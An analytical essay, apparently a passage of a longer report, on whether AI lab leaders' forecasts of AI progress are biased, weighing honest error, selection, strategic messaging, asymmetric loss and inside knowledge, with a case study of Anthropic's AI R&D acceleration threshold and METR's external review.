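Amodei's prediction about Nobel Prize winners is unusually useful because he gave a probability. In the March 2025 interview, he said it would take two, three or "maybe four years", and that he was 70 or 80% confident. His estimate also helps to interpret the "we expect" in Anthropic's announcement about powerful AI. If Amodei gave 70–80% to the whole period up to March 2029, he must have given less to the first two years, so his probability for early 2027 could easily have been 50% or lower.

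The January 2027 deadline comes first. AI already writes more than 90% of Anthropic's code, but software engineers also decide what to build and check that it works. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). That figure covers more than software engineering, so it can't settle whether the prediction is right. Amodei also did not say what share would count as "most".

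## If company forecasts are biased, what causes it?

In the predictions that can now be checked, lab leaders on average expected faster progress than occurred, but there are too few of these predictions to establish a bias. If a longer record establishes one, the right correction will depend on its cause. An official can apply the same discount to every forecast from a company that consistently makes the same honest mistake, but would need to vary the discount by audience if the company adjusts its forecasts to suit its listeners.

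Bias in company forecasts has four main possible causes. Forecasters may make honest errors. Labs may attract people who already expect fast progress. Companies may adjust their forecasts to please investors or reassure regulators. Or they may deliberately name early dates because they think a late warning does more harm than an early one (economists call this asymmetric loss). The forecasts may also be unbiased, and differ from outsiders' because lab staff know more. The table shows what a researcher should find in each case.

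| Explanation | Private forecasts | Staff and executives | Different audiences | As feedback arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error | As biased as public ones | Both biased | Hear the same forecast | Bias shrinks |
| Selection | As biased as public ones | Both earlier than outsiders | Hear the same forecast | Bias lasts while labs keep hiring optimists |
| Strategy | Less biased than public ones | Mainly public speakers biased | Hear different forecasts | Bias lasts while it pays |
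| Asymmetric loss | Single dates skewed, probabilities not | Depends on who bears the cost | Hear the same forecast if the costs are the same | Margin shrinks as the event approaches |
| Inside knowledge | Same as public ones | Both differ from outsiders | Hear the same forecast | No bias appears |

### Honest error and the selection of optimists

People tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take, which psychologists call the planning fallacy. An executive may also generalise too far from one company. AI took over coding faster at Anthropic than at most other companies, so Amodei may have assumed that other companies' staff worked like his own. Feedback should reduce such errors, and benchmark results arrive within months, so an honest lab should learn to predict them long before it learns to predict AGI.

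AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* describes how selection could bias forecasts. People's views on AI timelines depend partly on what they know and partly on their general optimism. Those who expect fast progress are more likely to go into AI, and those who think human-level AI is feasible soon are more likely to work on AGI. The field's average forecast will therefore be earlier than that of equally well-informed people outside it.

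Self-selection into AI labs can produce a large bias. Suppose well-informed people's predicted dates for a milestone follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of five years, and their average is exactly right. If the 20% with the earliest dates go to work for AI labs, the labs' average date will be 1.4 standard deviations, or seven years, too early, even if nobody exaggerates or misreads the evidence.

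AI Impacts estimated the size of the bias from public predictions about human-level AI. The median AGI researcher expected it about two decades sooner than the median AI researcher in other areas, who expected it several decades sooner than people outside the field. AI Impacts treated these gaps as rough upper limits on the bias and concluded that it was probably decades.

That estimate is weak. The collection's statements since 2000 include only 13 from AGI researchers, 16 from other AI researchers, six from futurists and six from everyone else. AI Impacts acknowledges that expertise or wishful thinking could explain the same gaps. The estimate also assumes that most of the error lies with the people who joined the field. If the milestone in the example above arrives seven years before the average predicted date, the people who joined labs are right and everyone else's predictions are too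 late. This is plausible, since outside forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress since 2022.

LEAP's industry experts and economists differ only slightly in their forecasts, which is also evidence against a selection effect that shifts timelines by decades. This evidence is limited, though, because everyone on the panel has a professional interest in AI.

### Forecasts made for an audience

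*Professional Forecasts of Interest Rates and Exchange Rates* (Mitchell and Pearce, 2004) summarises two opposing theories of how an audience distorts economists' forecasts. Some economists argue that forecasters herd, staying close to the consensus. Others, including Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999), argue that forecasters exaggerate their differences from it, because the rewards go to those who are right when others are wrong.

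Competition for praise can reward forecasters for exaggerating. Suppose a milestone has a 40% chance of arriving in 2029 and a 10% chance of arriving in 2027, and the press divides its praise equally among everyone who named the right year. If ten forecasters say 2029, each can expect 4% of the praise (40% divided by ten). A lone forecaster who says 2027 can expect 10%, despite believing that 2029 is four times as likely. Forecasters gain by switching years until the share of them naming each year equals that year's probability.

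If forecasters seek publicity by exaggerating in both directions, their forecasts spread out but the average is still right, because the early dates balance the late ones. A wish for publicity can therefore explain why some AI forecasts are extreme, but not why most of a group's forecasts would be too early, unless early dates attract more attention than late ones whether or not they prove correct. This is plausible for AI, since "AGI in two years" makes a better headline than "AGI in thirty".

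The evidence from economics is mixed. Laster and colleagues found support for their theory in forecasts of US economic growth, but their data identified only each forecaster's industry. Lamont (2002) found that economists who owned their firms, and so gained most from publicity, made more radical predictions in *Business Week*, and that economists became more radical with age.

Mitchell and Pearce checked these results with the *Wall Street Journal*'s panel of economists, whose names and employers appear beside their forecasts. They used six-month-ahead forecasts of two US interest rates and the yen–dollar exchange rate from 1982 to 2002. Independent forecasters made more extreme predictions than those at financial institutions, as the publicity theory implies, but economists' predictions did not become more extreme with age.

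Some of the panel also looked biased. Of the 33 economists who had made at least 20 forecasts, seven had an average error in forecasting the short-term interest rate that differed significantly from zero at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce one or two. But in about half the surveys nearly everyone missed in the same direction, so the seven are not independent cases. Most of the panel were also less accurate than a rule that assumed no change, even after twenty years of published feedback, which suggests that honest errors may not fade quickly.

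Concern for reputation can make forecasts vaguer as well as more extreme. In *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (2006), Ottaviani and Sørensen model forecasters who want to seem well informed. If the audience takes their forecasts at face value, the forecasters shift them toward the consensus, because the outcome will probably be close to it. Once the audience corrects for this, the forecasts become imprecise instead. When forecasters compete for a single prize, they exaggerate their differences. An executive with a reputation to protect would probably use phrases such as "as soon as" and "could", but an honestly uncertain one would use them too.

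### When warning too late costs more than warning too early

A company that warns governments about powerful AI may think that preparing a year too late is much worse than preparing a year too early. It would then forecast an earlier date than it expects. *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann, 2005) showed that even a slight asymmetry of this kind can make a rational forecaster fail the standard tests.

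The same economists offer a way forward in *Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality under Flexible Loss* (2005). Instead of assuming a loss function and testing whether the forecaster is rational, they assume that the forecaster is rational and estimate the loss function. For a predicted date, the cost of an error is

*α* × |error|^*p* if the event comes after the date

(1 − *α*) × |error|^*p* if it comes before

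The researcher chooses *p*. The loss rises in proportion to the error when *p* = 1 and with the square of the error when *p* = 2. An *α* of 0.5 means errors in both directions are equally bad, and a lower *α* means it is worse for the event to come before the forecast date, because the warning then came too late.

With *p* = 1, naming a date one month earlier adds *α* to the cost if the event comes after the date and saves 1 − *α* if it comes before. The best date is the one at which these balance:

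*α* × P(after) = (1 − *α*) × P(before)

This holds when P(before) equals *α*, so the share of events that came before their dates is an estimate of *α*. For any *p*, the estimate is

*α* = Σ |error|^(*p*−1) over events that came before / Σ |error|^(*p*−1) over all events

In the earlier example comparing the sign test with the Wilcoxon test, eight of the ten invented milestones came after their forecast dates, by 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 12 months, and two came before, by 1 and 2 months. With *p* = 1, *α* is 2/10, or 0.2, so the forecasts are rational if a late warning is four times as bad (0.8/0.2) as one that is early by the same amount. With *p* = 2, *α* is 3/57, or 0.053, and a late warning has to be 18 times as bad.

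Judging whether either ratio is believable requires knowledge of the company rather than statistics. Ten forecasts also provide little evidence about the ratio. For *p* = 1, an exact 95% interval for *α* runs from 0.025 to 0.56, so the company could regard a late warning as anything from 39 times as bad as an early one to slightly less bad.

Choosing *α* to fit can make any average error look rational, so the estimate alone doesn't show that a forecaster is rational. But if the asymmetry is constant, nothing known when the forecast was made should predict which side of the date the event falls on, and this can be tested. Suppose a lab has made 40 forecasts, and eight of the events came before their dates. *α* is again 0.2, so about four of the eight should come from the 20 forecasts made shortly before the lab raised money and four from the other 20. If one comes from the first group and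 seven from the second, an exact test gives a p-value of 4.4%, and a constant asymmetry no longer explains the record.

Elliott and colleagues applied their method to IMF and OECD forecasts of budget deficits in seven large economies, and allowing for asymmetry significantly changed some of their conclusions about whether the forecasts were rational. *Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality with Many Moments* (Lee and Wang, 2023) extends the method to cases where a researcher has many pieces of information to test and doesn't know which are valid and relevant. With only a few dozen AI forecasts, it is safer to choose one or two pieces of information in advance.

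The cost of forecasting a late date could rise when the lab is raising money. If that cost is a lower share price for the company, this is the same as the strategic explanation.

A simpler check is to ask companies for probabilities instead of single dates. A company that publishes a 20% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2030 doesn't need to build in a safety margin, because readers can add their own. Asymmetric loss is a good explanation if the company's single dates look too early but its probabilities are calibrated, and a poor one if its probabilities are also too high.

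### Testing for the most likely date

An executive who honestly reports the most likely date (the mode) will also seem to predict dates that are too early, because AI timelines usually have a long tail of late dates.

Dimitriadis, Patton and Schmidt test the same forecasts as means, as medians and as modes. The mode is the most likely date, at the peak of the distribution. The curve is flat there, so events should be about as likely to come just before that date as just after, and the test for a mode gives most weight to small forecast errors. Dimitriadis and colleagues also test weighted mixtures of the mean, median and mode, since a forecaster may report something in between.

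Suppose a lab has named dates for 60 milestones:

| Result | Milestones |
|---|---|
| More than three months early | 4 |
| Up to three months early | 12 |
| Up to three months late | 12 |
| More than three months late | 32 |

Of the 60 forecast events, 44 came later than predicted. If the predicted dates were medians, a split at least this uneven would happen about once in 2,500 times, so the forecasts fail badly as medians. But the near misses split evenly, with 12 early and 12 late, which fits forecasts of the most likely date, so the lab may not have misjudged anything.

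Near misses are only 24 of the 60 observations, so the test for a mode needs a lot of data. No AI lab has made 60 predictions whose dates have passed. It would be much quicker to ask executives whether they mean the most likely date or the date by which they think the event has an even chance of happening.

### Reasons to sound slow

These explanations assume that labs want progress to sound fast. Investors and recruits reward that, but fast progress can also bring new regulation or trigger a company's own safety policy. Anthropic's policy, for example, has a threshold for AI-accelerated research. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic meets this threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason.

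In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company's position was that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. METR also read a private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was a speedup of just under twofold, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but called it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a 1.97-fold speedup from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

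In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. The public report had therefore understated how close the company was to that threshold.

An estimate of 1.97 against a threshold of 2 resembles the deficit forecasts of just under 3% of GDP that some euro governments kept making. But it is only one estimate, and an honest one could easily fall there. METR's main analysis of benchmark scores put the acceleration since October 2025 at 1.9-fold, while other reasonable assumptions gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. Anthropic also didn't consistently play the subject down. In September Amodei publicly named AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI as his first concern and called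 for the industry to slow down.

METR (2026) also criticised Anthropic's previous risk report, from February, for relying on a small staff survey, counting one missing answer as a negative one, and overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research a lot before automating it fully. These faults appear to make the risk look smaller. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it based this on evidence that emerged after the model's release rather than on the report. Two reports from one company are too few to establish a pattern.

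Anthropic's statements to investors went further. The company filed publicly for its share sale on 26 October (Anthropic, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026, cover). In an early-November amendment, it wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In a second amendment, on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that a day earlier Anthropic had said its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

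This looks like a company that tells investors progress is fast and tells safety readers it is slower. Investors do give the company a reason to describe progress as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the original filing as playing down the danger and making automated research the core of the business plan, and an investor who accepts that plan would welcome news that the threshold had been met.

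The two November statements are compatible, as Zinner notes, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. Declaring the threshold met is also an admission under the safety policy, and a company selling shares has legal reasons to disclose a known risk. METR had published its findings five days earlier, so Anthropic may just have been responding to them. The change between August and November could reflect a new audience, new evidence or new scrutiny, and the dates alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

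The November statement is a forecast because it relies on expected progress. A coder should record it as a forecast with no deadline or probability.

### What lab staff can see

Lab employees may expect faster progress than outsiders simply because they have worked with unreleased models, sometimes for months.

METR's investigation was close to an experiment on this question because it gave outsiders access to insiders' data. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR's staff saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and the company's forecasts of a future model's results, and interviewed researchers. Based on this evidence, METR estimated a twofold acceleration. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

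Outsiders without the data had expected much less. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz argues that the released models alone could still be explained by a single jump with the pace otherwise unchanged, but that this explanation is hard to defend once the unreleased models are included. Lifland and colleagues moved their dates much earlier and named METR's report as the biggest reason. Showing outsiders the data closed the gap between their forecasts and the labs', which suggests that bias was not the gap's only cause.

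METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the details could help other developers go faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement. METR's evidence was also limited because it did not try the unreleased models and Anthropic could decline its requests for data.

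Access to a lab's models also brings impressions that are easy to misread. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the investigation, shows how this could fit with progress that is only twice as fast:

1. Better methods are only one source of progress, alongside more computing power for training. To double overall progress, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast.
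2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times.
3. New ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises the requirement to perhaps ten times.

Cotra calls the result very uncertain. But if it is roughly right, a researcher who feels 12 times faster and expects models to improve 12 times faster will be badly wrong without intending to mislead.

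Inside knowledge should also give labs the greatest advantage over outsiders in short-range forecasts, because a lab that has nearly finished training its next model knows a lot about the next six months and much less about the next five years. Most of the lab leaders' settled predictions covered two years or less, yet the predicted events still came late more often than early. If unreleased models were the reason for the leaders' early dates, their staff should expect the same dates, but Greenblatt could name only two people at Anthropic who did.

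### Comparisons that could separate the causes

A researcher could pair a company's statements to investors with its statements to regulators about the same quantity in the same month. Like the comparison of official and private budget forecasts, this test doesn't require knowing the outcomes. If the statements to investors predict faster progress in at least nine of ten independent pairs, the sign test rejects the hypothesis that the audience makes no difference. The public and private versions of Anthropic's August report, one such pair, differed more in emphasis than in their central estimate.

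An anonymous survey could ask a company's staff and executives the same forecasting questions and pay them for accuracy. If staff agree with outsiders and only executives name early dates, selection in hiring is not the cause, and strategy becomes more likely. This would not prove strategy is the cause, because companies may promote their most optimistic people. Surveying new employees on their first day would measure selection more directly, since they have not yet seen any unreleased models. If their forecasts become earlier over the following months, the cause is either what they have learned or pressure from colleagues, and comparing the forecasts with outcomes would help to show which.

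One test is to compare executives' forecasts before and after their company files to sell shares, when exaggeration becomes legally riskier. If they then give later dates or hedge more, they probably slanted their earlier forecasts. AI news also changes forecasts, so the researcher needs to compare the company with a similar lab that stays private over the same period. In Anthropic's case, METR's findings came out ten days after the filing and would obscure any effect of the law. Lawyers may also remove forecasts, so the researcher should count the predictions that disappear as well as those that change.

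Private forecasts would be the best evidence, and outside evaluators have begun to see some. METR has read Anthropic's forecasts of a future model's results. When that model is finished, METR could compare the forecasts with its actual scores and publish the size and direction of the errors without revealing how the model works.
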